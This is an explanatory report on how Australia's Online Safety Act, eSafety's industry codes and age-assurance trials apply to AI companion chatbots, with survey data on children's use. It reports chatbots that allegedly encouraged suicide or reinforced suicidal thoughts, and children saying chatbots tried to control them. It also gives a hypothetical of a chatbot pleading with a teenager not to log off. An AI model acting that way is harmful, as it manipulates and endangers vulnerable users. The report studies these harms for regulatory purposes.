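# Australia's online safety regime and the regulation of AI companions

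## AI companions, the eSafety Commissioner and the laws in play

An AI companion is a generative chatbot designed or used for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Well-known examples include Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Chai. In Australia these chatbots come under the Online Safety Act 2021, a federal law that the eSafety Commissioner enforces. Both the Commissioner and the Commissioner's office are usually called "eSafety". Since March 2026, enforceable codes under the Act have limited what these chatbots may produce for users under 18. In November 2026 Parliament passed a broader duty of care, which also covers emotional dependence.

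### From language model to companion

An AI companion's character is produced by a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. The same kind of model can draft a business letter in one product and play a boyfriend in another. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) attributes the difference to the developer's retraining of the model, which shifts its default manner, and to the developer's system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The prompt can set a name, a backstory and a way of talking, and can instruct the model to stay in character.

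A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so for the character to seem to remember, the app has to store details, such as a dog's name, an exam on Friday or a quarrel at home, and add the relevant ones to the user's next message. Many companions also send proactive messages. An ordinary chatbot waits for a question, but a companion app can trigger the model itself and send the result to the user's phone as if the character had been thinking of them. Some products add a customisable avatar, a voice, or romantic and sexual features.

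Much of what defines an AI companion therefore sits outside the model, in instructions and software that the app's provider controls. Users often write part of it too. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a market of ready-made and user-made characters, from friends and romantic partners to anime figures and animals, most of them highly affirming.

Fraser and colleagues review research in which people typically know that the chatbot is not a person and still find the exchange meaningful, because conversational language triggers social responses more or less automatically. Loneliness plays a part for some, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. Many people start with a practical purpose and gradually come to use the chatbot in more personal ways.

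eSafety's researchers use marketing to distinguish AI companions from general assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) class a product as an assistant if its maker sells it mainly as a tool for tasks and learning, and as a companion if its maker sells it mainly as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance. They acknowledge that the boundary is fading, as both kinds now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation, and warn that their labels do not settle a product's legal status.

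### How many Australian children use them

Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026, just before the codes began to apply to chatbots. They found that 78% had ever used an assistant and 65% had done so in the past four weeks, while 8% had ever used a companion and 4% had done so in the past four weeks. ChatGPT had been used by 70% of the children, and Character.AI, the most popular companion, by 5%. The researchers estimate that, of the roughly 2.5 million Australians of that age, about 1.9 million have used assistants and about 200,000 have used companions.

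A figure of about 80% also circulates, but it mostly measures use of assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companions. eSafety announced in March 2026 that 79% of children had used "either an AI companion or AI assistant", and nearly all of them had used an assistant. About a tenth as many had tried a companion app. The survey reported in the UTS article found that 20% of young users turned to these tools daily for any purpose, including homework. The article misreports this as daily use for advice about health, feelings and life's challenges.

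Companion use varies less by age than by mental health or sexuality. Some 6% of children aged 10 to 12 had used a companion, compared with 10% of those aged 13 to 15 and 9% of those aged 16 and 17. The share was 17% among children with a diagnosed mental health condition and 7% among children without any disability. It was 27% among sexually diverse teenagers and 8% among heterosexual teenagers, though the sample included only 96 sexually diverse teenagers. About 2% of all children had used a companion whose terms of use restrict it to adults.

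Companion apps account for only a small part of children's use of AI for companionship, however. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. For social uses alone (hanging out, role play, flirting), the share was 28% of assistant users and 43% of companion users. But because many more children had used assistants, about 22% of all children had used an assistant socially, compared with roughly 3% for a companion. The companion estimate is rough because it is based on 77 children. Even so, a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of the behaviour that worries regulators.

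Of the surveyed children who had used an AI assistant or companion, 20% reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common complaint, at 13%, was that the chatbot had tried to control them in some way. Another 6% reported harmful advice, and 5% of the teenagers had encountered sexual images or sexual chat. The questions did not separate assistants from companions, so the answers cannot show which kind is worse.

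These figures are self-reported by children whom a commercial online panel recruited through their parents. Quotas and weighting matched the sample to the population on age, gender, region and several other traits, but families who sign up for online surveys may differ from other families. The 8% could well be too low, because children may not have reported using companions. Only 43% of parents whose child had used one knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants, and a child who hides an app from a parent has some reason to hide it from a survey sent through that parent.

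### The cases that prompted regulation

A few deaths did more than any survey to put AI companions on the political agenda. Fraser and colleagues list the main ones. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after a sustained romantic exchange with a character on Character.AI. A Belgian father died after conversations on Chai that reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Adam Raine died after long use of ChatGPT, a general assistant, while in acute distress. Lawsuits alleging harm to mental health followed, and OpenAI and Character.AI tightened their internal rules. Between August and November 2025, Australia, California and New York brought in enforceable rules on companion chatbots.

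These cases do not show how often such harm occurs. Fraser and colleagues call them "sentinel events" because they reveal plausible ways in which a chatbot could seriously harm a vulnerable person, without establishing that companion use causes suicide in general. The known cases are rare relative to the number of users, but they are probably undercounted because coroners and clinicians seldom record whether someone had been talking to an AI. Fraser and colleagues apply OpenAI's reported rate of 0.15% for conversations about suicide to some 800 million users and estimate that more than a million such conversations occur each week. This estimate measures how many people in distress write to a chatbot, but not how many of them come away worse or better.

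The Australian evidence was even thinner when the rules were made, months before the systematic survey. In eSafety's announcement of the codes that cover chatbots, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, cited "anecdotal reports" of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with AI companions. She also cited recent reports of chatbots that had "allegedly" encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm in conversations with children.

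eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) dates the start of work on the Phase 2 codes to July 2024, when eSafety asked industry bodies to draft codes on pornography, extreme violence and material encouraging self-harm across the whole internet. AI companions were one part of that plan. By June 2025, eSafety had objected that the draft measures for companion chatbots did not cover chatbots inside messaging services and social media.

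### eSafety and the Online Safety Act

eSafety began in 2015 with a single purpose, the protection of children online, and its remit later grew to cover all Australians, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Act 2021 receives Royal Assent*. The Commissioner is an independent statutory office holder, which means that the post and its powers come from legislation. One part of the job is handling complaints about cyberbullying of children, abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted content. A second, described in eSafety's *Industry regulation*, is to watch how companies meet the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The government's Expectations are not binding in themselves, but eSafety can compel a company to report on how it meets them.

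The third part, the codes and standards, matters most for AI companions. Industry associations draft a code for their section of the online industry, and the Commissioner registers it if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If the code falls short, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. eSafety enforces both codes and standards.

A few definitions in the Act determine whether any of this applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. In the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), "material" includes text, speech, images and data in any combination, and a service provides material as soon as one end-user can access it or receives it. A chatbot's reply to a single child therefore counts, even if no one else ever sees it. The Act also extends to conduct outside Australia, and an online service of this kind falls outside the Act only if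 none of its material is available to users in the country.

The Act divides the online industry into eight sections. Five are mostly infrastructure or gateways: internet providers, hosting services, equipment makers, app stores and search engines. Social media services exist mainly so that users can interact with each other. Relevant electronic services connect users through email, messaging, chat and online games. The last section, designated internet services, covers most other websites and apps that give people material.

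A standalone companion app usually falls into that last category because its user is talking to a model, while the definitions of social media and messaging depend on contact between two or more human users. A companion built into a social network or messaging app can fall under the rules for those services instead, which is why eSafety emphasised the point in June 2025.

The Act also sorts harmful material into two classes, based on Australia's ratings for films and games. Class 1, the more serious, is broadly material that the national classification scheme would refuse to rate. Class 2 is legal for adults but restricted, and is broadly material that would be rated X18+ (explicit sex) or R18+ (other high-impact content). The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards, or Phase 1, cover classes 1A and 1B, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. The Age-Restricted Material Codes, or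 Phase 2, cover class 2 and the rest of class 1, called class 1C. eSafety says the strictest measures in the Phase 2 codes apply to pornography, high-impact violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

Film ratings suit some of what an AI companion can produce, such as sexually explicit messages or instructions for self-harm, which have rough equivalents on screen. They don't suit a chatbot pleading with a 13-year-old not to log off, because no single line of the exchange would earn an R18+ rating and any harm would build up over weeks.

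The social media minimum age, in force since December 2025, requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, as eSafety's *Connected curious cautious* (2026) sets out. The digital duty of care covers AI chatbots, games and apps, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). It replaces the industry codes, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The age-restricted code for designated internet services had been in force for less than nine months when Parliament voted to replace it.

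### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Parliament passes the Online Safety Act; in September eSafety starts work on industry codes |
| 23 January 2022 | The Act takes effect |
| December 2023 to December 2024 | The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards take effect in stages |
| July 2024 | eSafety asks five industry associations to draft the Age-Restricted Material Codes |
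| November 2024 | Parliament passes the social media minimum age |
| 27 June 2025 | eSafety registers the first three age-restricted codes (search engines, hosting, internet providers) |
| 9 September 2025 | eSafety registers the other six, including the code for designated internet services |
| October 2025 | eSafety sends transparency notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI |
| 10 December 2025 | The social media minimum age takes effect |
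| 27 December 2025 | The first three age-restricted codes take effect |
| 9 March 2026 | The other six take effect, and with them the main rules for AI companions |
| September 2026 | The government releases a draft of the digital duty of care |
| 25 November 2026 | Parliament passes the digital duty of care |

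## What the industry codes require of a companion chatbot

### How an industry code is made

In Australia, technology companies write the first draft of the online safety rules that will bind them. eSafety first sends a notice to the industry associations, which must consult the public on their draft. The Commissioner then decides whether to register the draft or write a standard herself. Before the Online Safety Act, a 1999 Act already let internet industry bodies write codes and let the broadcasting regulator make a standard where a code was missing or deficient (Federal Register of Legislation, 1999).

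eSafety used its own version of that power in the first phase, on unlawful material. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* records codes for six of the eight sections of the industry, all registered in 2023. For the other two, messaging and gaming services and designated internet services, eSafety wrote standards. A standard is easier to enforce. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), a guide for companies, eSafety can take a company to court for breaching a standard, whereas a company that breaches a code faces court penalties only if it then disobeys a direction to comply.

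Five associations drafted the age-restricted codes. eSafety lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the members of one of them, the Digital Industry Group. The associations sought public comment on the drafts from 22 October to 22 November 2024, received an extension to take account of the new social media minimum age, and submitted the drafts in February and March 2025. On 20 April 2025 the Commissioner told them that her preliminary view was that the drafts did not provide appropriate safeguards, and she gave them a month to revise.

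eSafety's published account describes the April objection only in general terms. The specific complaint, about companions inside messaging services and social media, came in June, after the associations had sent in their revisions. The versions that eSafety registered on 9 September 2025 close that gap: the codes for social media and for messaging and gaming each contain a separate risk assessment and separate duties for an "AI companion chatbot feature".

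### Which chatbots the main code covers

A standalone companion app comes under the code for designated internet services, published as eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025). The code's chatbot rules apply to a "high impact generative AI" service. An app is in this category if it uses a machine-learning model to let users produce material and can produce any of five restricted kinds, unless its controls make the risk of producing them "immaterial". Companionship is not a criterion, so the same test applies to Replika and to a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

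eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines the five kinds in the Head Terms, the opening part that all the age-restricted codes share.

| Restricted material | What it covers | Can plain text qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Sexually explicit images and video; depictions or descriptions of specific fetish practices | Only descriptions of fetish practices |
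| High-impact sexually explicit material | High-impact descriptions of sexual activity | Yes |
| Self-harm material | Encouragement, promotion or instruction for suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | Yes |
| High-impact violence material | Shocking, gratuitous or exploitative images of violence or gore, real or presented as real | No |
| Violence instruction material | Encouragement, promotion or instruction for violence intended to kill or seriously injure | Yes |

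For a text-based companion, erotic role-play falls mainly in the second row. The self-harm row covers only material that encourages, promotes or explains self-harm. A chatbot therefore produces restricted material if it gives a suicidal 14-year-old a method, but not if it responds by cheerfully changing the subject.

eSafety reads "immaterial" strictly. A risk is immaterial if its consequences would be insignificant or its likelihood very low, and eSafety considers the consequences of generating such material almost always significant. That leaves only the likelihood to argue about. The guidance recommends screening a model's training data, the users' prompts and the model's outputs, and it names "virtual girlfriend apps" as more likely to be high-risk because they are interactive. It also concedes that even services with clear prohibitions usually carry some risk that users will get around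 the safeguards. A companion app would therefore need unusually good filters to leave the category. But eSafety gives no figure for "very low", so a provider cannot tell from the guidance whether one explicit reply in a thousand attempts is acceptable.

The company that supplies the underlying model has far lighter duties. A business that provides pre-trained models for other companies to build into their products counts as an "enterprise" service, which the code places in the lowest risk tier without any assessment. Its only duty in that tier is to tell eSafety about changes that significantly raise or lower the risk of children generating pornography or self-harm material. All other duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which writes the character's instructions and runs the app but may be unable to retrain the model or inspect how it works.

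### The risk assessment

Under clause 4 of the code, a provider must separately rate the risk that Australian children will use its service to generate each of the five kinds of restricted material. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3, so the same app can be in Tier 1 for sexual text and Tier 3 for violent images. A service whose sole or predominant purpose is to generate one kind of restricted material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind. Providers could also skip the assessment by placing themselves in Tier 1 before the code took effect.

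Clause 5 lists what a provider must consider where relevant. The list includes:

- whether the service permits the material, and how much of its content is likely to be of that kind
- the ages of its users, and how many Australians and Australian children use it each month
- its terms of use
- likely changes to its functions or scale
- the controls it has already put in place.

The provider must write down its assessment method, assign the assessment to people with relevant skills and record the reasons for the result. Providers of services already running when the code took effect on 9 March 2026 had to complete their first assessment within six months.

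The code attaches no weights or thresholds to these factors, so two honest providers could put similar apps in different tiers. eSafety advises a provider whose service falls between two tiers to choose the higher one. It can also demand a provider's rating and the reasons for it. Under the Head Terms, the code's criteria determine the correct tier, even if the provider has chosen another. A provider that puts its app in too low a tier is therefore in breach if it neglects the duties of the higher one, though eSafety has to discover the error before it can enforce those duties.

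### Age checks, filters and testing

Clause 10.1 requires Tier 1 providers to apply age assurance and access controls either before a user enters the service or before they generate the restricted material. An app may therefore leave its ordinary chat open and check age only for its erotic mode. A typed date of birth is not enough. Photo identification, facial age estimation and credit card checks can all qualify, though they differ in accuracy. The duty applies only where a check is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. Providers must also keep testing and monitoring how well their checks work.

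In Tier 2, clause 10.2 gives the provider a choice. It can check ages in the same way, or it can reduce harmful outputs by doing all of the following:

1. Put in place systems that prevent the service from generating the restricted material.
2. Regularly review and test its models for the risk that someone will use them to generate it.
3. Promptly adjust the models and add safeguards after each review or test.

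Under the guidance attached to this clause, providers that lack sufficient visibility into or control over their models may rely on other available systems, such as a filter that screens replies before the user sees them.

A Tier 2 provider has to test its model only if it chooses to filter. If it checks ages instead, it has to test the age check rather than the model, even if the model readily produces explicit or dangerous replies. Nothing else in clause 10.1 limits what the chatbot may produce for a 15-year-old who gets past the check. This approach suits pornography, which adults may lawfully see, much better than encouragement of suicide, because an age check does not protect a vulnerable 19-year-old.

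A Tier 3 service has no duties under the code's table for high-impact generative AI. An app that leaves that category because its risk is immaterial moves to the code's general table, where even a Tier 3 service must notify eSafety of changes that significantly affect the risk of generating pornography or self-harm material. The safer app therefore has one more duty than an app that stays in the category with a Tier 3 rating.

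### Crisis information, complaints and reports

The code requires little of providers when users are in crisis. A provider with a Tier 1 rating for any restricted material must maintain a place on or via its service for safety information, including how to contact counselling and support services. A page in the settings menu would probably be enough. The code does not require the chatbot to give a helpline number when a user mentions suicide, or to pass the conversation to a person. By contrast, eSafety says search engines must provide crisis prevention information to users who search for self-harm material.

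Tier 1 and Tier 2 providers must give users a way to report restricted material to them. Tier 1 providers must put the reporting tool on the service's own interface, accept complaints about their compliance with the code, and refer serious unresolved complaints to eSafety. Providers in both tiers must tell eSafety about significant technical changes that affect the risk.

eSafety can also require a provider in Tier 1 or Tier 2 to report on its compliance, with details of its risk assessment. The provider has two months to answer, but no first report can fall due until the code has been in force for a year, which means 9 March 2027. Until then eSafety has to rely on its other powers, on complaints and on its own testing.

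Several general clauses soften these duties. Under the Head Terms, a provider must be able to show that its steps are reasonable given the risk, its size and capacity, and its users' rights, including privacy and freedom of expression. In some cases it may be appropriate to take "no steps" on a particular measure. The presence of restricted material on a service does not in itself prove a breach, so a screenshot of one explicit conversation with a child is evidence that a safeguard failed but may not be enough to establish a breach. For the first six months, a provider with reasonable grounds for falling short could also avoid a breach by showing eSafety that it was working towards compliance by 9 September 2026.

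Under the Head Terms, the codes do not require any company to monitor private communications between end-users. This limit protects companion companies less than messaging services, because an end-user must be a natural person, which excludes a chatbot. On a plain reading, a companion company cannot use the limit to avoid screening what its own model produces.

### One app, assessed twice

Suppose a small company runs Wren, a text-only companion app built on a licensed model. Wren has 60,000 monthly users in Australia, and a fair number of them are 15 to 17. The company's terms restrict the app to adults, but it checks age only by asking users to type their date of birth.

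In the first version, Wren permits erotic role-play. The app can generate restricted material and has no controls that make the risk immaterial, so it is a high-impact generative AI service. Romance is its main selling point and explicit chat is one feature among several, so the automatic Tier 1 rating does not apply and the company has to do a risk assessment. Because much of the conversation is likely to be explicit and teenagers clearly use the app, a careful assessor would rate the risk high for sexually explicit material, and also for online pornography if the role-play extends to fetishes. If the model usually refuses requests about self-harm but sometimes complies when playing a character, the risk for self-harm material would be moderate. The risk for instructions for violence might be low, and a text-only app cannot produce violent images.

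The company must now replace the date-of-birth box with a proper age check. If the check covers the whole app, it also satisfies the Tier 2 duty on self-harm. If it covers only the erotic mode, minors can still use the rest of the app, and the company has to filter self-harm material and test the model for it.

In the second version, the company bans erotic role-play and filters both prompts and replies. Its testers find that a persistent teenager can still get explicit text by rephrasing a request. The risk is no longer high but is still material, so Wren moves to Tier 2 for sexual material. It stays in Tier 2 for self-harm.

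| Duty | Erotic role-play permitted | Erotic role-play filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Check ages and block minors | Yes, for sexual material | Optional, as an alternative to filtering |
| Filter outputs, test the model and fix failures | For self-harm, unless the age check covers the whole app | For sexual and self-harm material, unless the company checks ages |
| Enforce clear terms, offer a reporting tool and explain its safety measures | Yes | Yes |
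| Employ or have access to qualified safety staff, and train those who handle reports | Yes | Yes |
| Tell users about eSafety, tell eSafety about significant changes and report to it on request | Yes | Yes |
| Put the reporting tool on the app's interface, take complaints and refer unresolved ones to eSafety | Yes | No |
| Provide safety information with counselling and support contacts | Yes | No |
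| Review the reporting system every year and consult community groups, academics and governments | Yes | No |
| Consider safer features before a change that significantly raises the risk | Yes | No |

A still better filter could make the risk immaterial for all five kinds of material. Wren would then leave the category, and if it also had low ratings in the ordinary assessment, the company would only have to notify eSafety of significant changes. This gives the company a commercial reason to filter well, because it could keep its teenage users and avoid the cost of age checks. How well the incentive works depends on whether anyone can show that the filter is as good as the company claims.

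The company also has no duty to provide counselling contacts in the filtered version, although that is the version teenagers may freely use. It doesn't have any duty concerning how attached users become in either version.

### Companions inside social networks, messaging apps and games

Each online service must follow the age-restricted code closest to its predominant purpose. A companion in a social network comes under the social media code, eSafety's *Schedule 4* (2025). One in a messaging app, dating app or multiplayer game comes under eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025). Both codes require the provider to assess the companion feature separately from the rest of the service, across the same five kinds of material. On a social network, the central duties are the same as for a standalone app. The provider must check ages if the companion is in Tier 1, and can choose between checking ages and filtering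 if it is in Tier 2. Messaging and gaming services must also check ages where the companion's risk is highest.

The main social media code, including its rules on AI companions, covers a private conversation with a chatbot character on a social network. Social media companies have a separate code for their messaging features, but it concerns communication between two or more end-users, and a private conversation with a chatbot has only one.

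The codes differ most in how they define a companion chatbot. A standalone service qualifies if it can generate restricted material. A feature of a social network or messaging app must also be "designed to simulate personal relationships", meaning a friendship or an intimate partnership, and a note excludes assistants that focus on productivity. A general assistant inside a messaging app can therefore fall outside the companion rules even if a teenager uses it as a friend. This matters because, in the survey by Herbert and colleagues, far more children had used assistants socially than had used companions.

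An assistant with its own sign-up or website may count as a separate service, which would narrow the gap by bringing it under the code for standalone apps. eSafety's guidance also suggests at one point that any generative AI built into a social network or messaging app triggers the companion rules. But the guidance then repeats the narrower definition, and the text of the code would carry more weight than the guidance in a dispute.

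Single-player games are a harder case because the messaging and gaming code covers games that people play with each other. A solo game with a conversational companion character instead falls under the code for designated internet services. If the game's predominant purpose is entertainment, it appears to come under the rules for classified films and games, which were written more with age ratings and warning labels in mind than generated conversation.

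### Model platforms and app stores

Some companions do not come from a companion company at all. A user can download a model that someone else has trained for erotic role-play and run it at home. The sites that offer such models are "model distribution platforms" if they also let users upload models, as Hugging Face does. Clause 11 gives them a short list of duties. A platform must:

- tell customers, in its policies or contracts, that they have to obey Australian content laws
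- act against customers who break those terms, for example with a warning or a suspension
- let users contact it about breaches, and direct them to information about the law and eSafety
- respond to eSafety promptly, and report on its compliance when eSafety asks.

A model distribution platform does not have to assess risk, check ages or test the models it hosts. Material that a user generates with a downloaded model and keeps elsewhere is not part of the platform's service. Under a further note, a platform that lets visitors run a model on the site is still not a high-impact generative AI service, even if the model can generate restricted material. A child who would face an age check on a companion app might therefore be able to access a similar model on a distribution platform without an age check.

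The requirements for these platforms are light because they may host large numbers of models, many unrelated to conversation, and the person who uploads or adapts a model usually knows more about its purpose than the platform does. But the uploader may be an anonymous hobbyist overseas, whom eSafety would find much harder to pursue than a company.

According to eSafety, app stores have had to check users' ages since 9 September 2026 before letting them download or buy an app rated 18+. They must also make sure that apps carry suitable ratings and display those ratings clearly. The age check does not apply to companion apps rated for younger teenagers or to companions that run in a web browser.

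### What the rules on unlawful material add

The Unlawful Material Codes and Standards cover material that is off limits even to adults, including child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, so an age check does not make it lawful. eSafety applies them to text as well as images, and to AI-generated as well as real material. An exploitative description of a child is enough to be covered. An adult's erotic role-play with a character written as a 13-year-old can therefore fall under these rules. On a natural reading, sexual role-play with a user who is a child can too.

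The relevant rules for standalone services are in the standard that eSafety wrote, which took effect on 22 December 2024. It has its own high-impact generative AI category for services that can generate material that would be X18+ or refused classification. Strong nudity at the R18+ level does not meet that threshold. The same exception for immaterial risk applies, and suppliers of models to other businesses are again in the lowest tier. Providers in the high-impact category must consider safer features before a material change, tell eSafety about relevant new features as soon as practicable after deciding to introduce them, and refer unresolved complaints.

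A company usually has to follow both sets of rules, which sometimes classify its service differently. For example, a social network with a chat function follows the messaging standard for unlawful material, because a standard prevails over a code, but it follows the social media codes for age-restricted material.

The unlawful-material code for search engines requires search companies to make clear when a user is interacting with an AI feature. The age-restricted code for standalone services has no similar rule requiring a companion app to tell a child that the character is a machine, although most users already know this.

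### Should industry write its own rules?

eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, a fact sheet, describes the codes as "drafted by industry, for industry". The practical argument for this method is that companies know what their systems can do. The choice between filtering and age checks looks like the work of people who understand that some apps can control their outputs well and others cannot. So does the allowance for providers who license a model and cannot see inside it. A regulator working alone might have demanded one method from everyone, or written a rule that only the largest developers could follow. Companies also have less excuse for failing to meet rules that their own associations proposed.

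The risk is capture, in which a regulated industry bends the rules towards its own interests. The drafting history gives this worry some support. The gap that eSafety found in June 2025 concerned chatbots inside social networks and messaging apps, which several members of the Digital Industry Group run. The gap may have been an oversight, but it suited those members. Specialist companion companies seem to have had less influence, since none appears among the members that eSafety names as examples for the five associations. Big platforms may therefore have written the rules for smaller rivals as well as for themselves.

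The public had little say in the codes. ACCAN, a consumer group for communications users, generally welcomed the earlier codes on unlawful material but objected to the short time for public comment. Consultation on the codes for age-restricted material lasted a month and ended about seven months before eSafety asked for stronger rules for companion chatbots. The industry associations also run the reviews of the codes, the first due after two years, and consult eSafety confidentially before releasing a revised draft.

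eSafety could refuse to register a code. It rejected the drafts at first, asked for more on companions, and got it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the Commissioner judges whether a draft is adequate, not whether it is the best available. She also has to weigh any remaining flaws against the delay of starting a standard from scratch. Even without that delay, the companion rules took effect 20 months after the first notices.

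eSafety wrote the standard on unlawful material itself, so the standard offers a rough comparison with the companion rules. It also has a category for high-impact generative AI, an exception for immaterial risk and light duties for model suppliers, so industry drafting cannot fully explain those features of the companion rules. Industry drafting also does not explain why the rules leave out emotional dependence, since the Act ties codes of this kind to classes of material. Industry's influence is easier to see in details such as the permission to take no steps, the year without compliance reports and the industry-run reviews.

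## How age checks work and how well they performed in trials

The codes make some companion providers check their users' ages but let them choose the method. A provider can look up a date of birth (verification), use software to estimate age from a face or voice (estimation), or deduce age from other facts, such as an account's history (inference). The main Australian evidence on all three methods comes from the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the federal government commissioned. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company, ran the trial and published the results in ten parts, beginning with the *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025).

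### Verification: documents, banks and digital identity

Verification starts with a date of birth from a trustworthy source, such as a passport, a government database or a bank's customer records. The checking company then has to confirm that the date belongs to the person using the app, often by comparing a live selfie with the photo on the document. It can then send the app a simple answer, such as "over 18", without sharing the person's name, document or date of birth.

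A digital identity wallet lets users prove their age once, keep the verified result on a phone and share it with each service that requests it.

Calculating age from a date of birth is easy, so the errors come from the document or from linking it to the person. A photo may be unreadable, the face match may fail, or the person may have no suitable document. The Age Check Certification Scheme found gaps in remote communities, where people more often lack identity documents and internet access. Several verification companies also could not check a document's current status with the government.

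The trial included tests by mystery shoppers, who used the systems as ordinary customers would. In those tests, the best verification systems wrongly refused 3.07% of eligible people and wrongly accepted 2.95% of ineligible people. The main report gives an average accuracy of 97.05%, which is exactly 100% minus 2.95%, so it is unclear whether these numbers describe the best systems or typical ones.

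### Estimation: faces, voices and hands

In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie and a model trained on photos of people of known age estimates how old they are. The app receives either that estimate or a yes or no on whether the user is old enough. A well-designed system then deletes the image. Unlike facial recognition, facial age estimation does not try to identify the person. Some companies use voice or hand movements instead, but the Age Check Certification Scheme treats these methods as less mature in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025).

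People of the same age can look years apart, so some error in estimating age from a face is unavoidable. Poor light, an awkward angle or a cheap camera adds more. *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute, has presented data on the effect of such "nuisance factors", including what the person is doing at the time. Images of children are particularly difficult to collect because developers need a parent's consent. The British government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* links the shortage of suitable images to trouble telling apart people in narrow age bands and to bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

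Services deal with the uncertainty by adding a buffer around the legal age. In the trial team's example for an age limit of 18, a service admits anyone who looks 21 or older, refuses anyone who looks under 15 and sends everyone in between to another check. Engineers call this a waterfall. The service tries the least intrusive method first and asks for a document only if the result is still uncertain.

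### Inference: accounts and behaviour

In the trial team's example of inference, a checking company finds a name and address on the Australian electoral roll, confirms that they belong to the user and concludes that the user is probably over 18, because people must be at least 18 to vote. Other systems rely on school enrolment, purchases, the history of an email address, or when and how someone uses a service. Nine companies took part in this part of the trial, and most of their real-time systems gave an answer in under five seconds.

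An age inference is more reliable when the fact it relies on is closely linked to age. Being on the electoral roll is strong evidence. A simple writing style is much weaker evidence, because the writer may be a child, a tired adult or someone using a second language. The Age Check Certification Scheme warned of bias where signals vary with culture, language or income. The inference chapter of its main report describes some systems as highly reliable but gives no error rates, so a companion provider cannot compare their accuracy with that of face scans or document checks.

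General chatbots have begun to use inference too. OpenAI started introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when it is active, how it is used and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly treated as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie check.

This kind of prediction requires no action from most users, and the system can revise it as evidence accumulates. It is least reliable at sign-up, when an account has almost no history. A companion app that relied on it alone would have to treat every new user as a minor at first or risk showing adult material to children in their first conversations.

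### The design of the national trial

The government department responsible for communications funded the trial, which covered 48 companies and more than 60 technologies. The Age Check Certification Scheme assessed verification systems from 24 companies, estimation systems from 13 and inference systems from nine. The trial also examined parental controls, parental consent and combinations of methods.

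The team ran laboratory tests, sent out mystery shoppers, interviewed the companies and compared their published claims with what their systems did. It also tested systems with about 1,250 to 1,300 people at 11 schools in five states and territories. None of the schools was in New South Wales, the most populous state.

The trial team examined whether age-check technology works in general. It did not assess every product the same way, rank the companies or judge whether any complied with Australian law. It left policymakers to decide how much error is acceptable.

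The first of the Age Assurance Technology Trial's 12 findings is that age assurance can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". The trial found no substantial technological obstacle, but also no single method that suits every use or is guaranteed to work in every setting. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* describes age assurance as "practical and achievable".

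### Errors near 16 and 18

Face estimation systems let most 15-year-olds through when the age limit was 16 with no buffer, a less encouraging result than the headline finding.

| True age | Share that the systems judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |

These figures cover systems from six companies. The Age Check Certification Scheme left out two more because their consistently poor results would have skewed the table, so the average for all the systems it tested at this limit would have been worse. The table lists wrongful rejection rates of 13.9% for 16-year-olds and 8.7% for 17-year-olds, but the accompanying text gives 8.5% and 2.6%.

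The 73% pass rate among 15-year-olds suggests that the systems tend to overestimate teenagers' ages, because fewer than half would have passed if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely. The results at an age limit of 13 suggest the same tendency, with 63% of 12-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds passing.

Age 18 matters most for companion apps because it is the limit in the codes. The volume on estimation has detailed tables for 13 and 16 but not for 18. For 18, it gives the average gap between estimated and true age, about 2.2 years for people aged 16 and 17 and 2.4 years for those aged 18 to 20. Wrong admissions approach zero only once the estimated age reaches 21 or 22. According to a summary figure, most systems correctly accepted at least 92% of eligible people at the 18 limit "when estimated age ≥ 19", but there is no matching figure for the share of 16- and 17-year-olds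 who got through.

Accuracy varied widely between suppliers. Yoti, a British company, had an average error of under two years for people aged 13 to 20. IDMission's system had an average error above 4.5 years in laboratory and school tests, and often passed underage users. The page about IDMission also lists an average error of less than one year, without reconciling the two numbers.

The main report records that most of the verification companies tested for resistance to cheating in the laboratory passed. A companion provider cannot work out from this count how many attempts to cheat by real teenagers would succeed.

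### Differences by skin tone, sex and age

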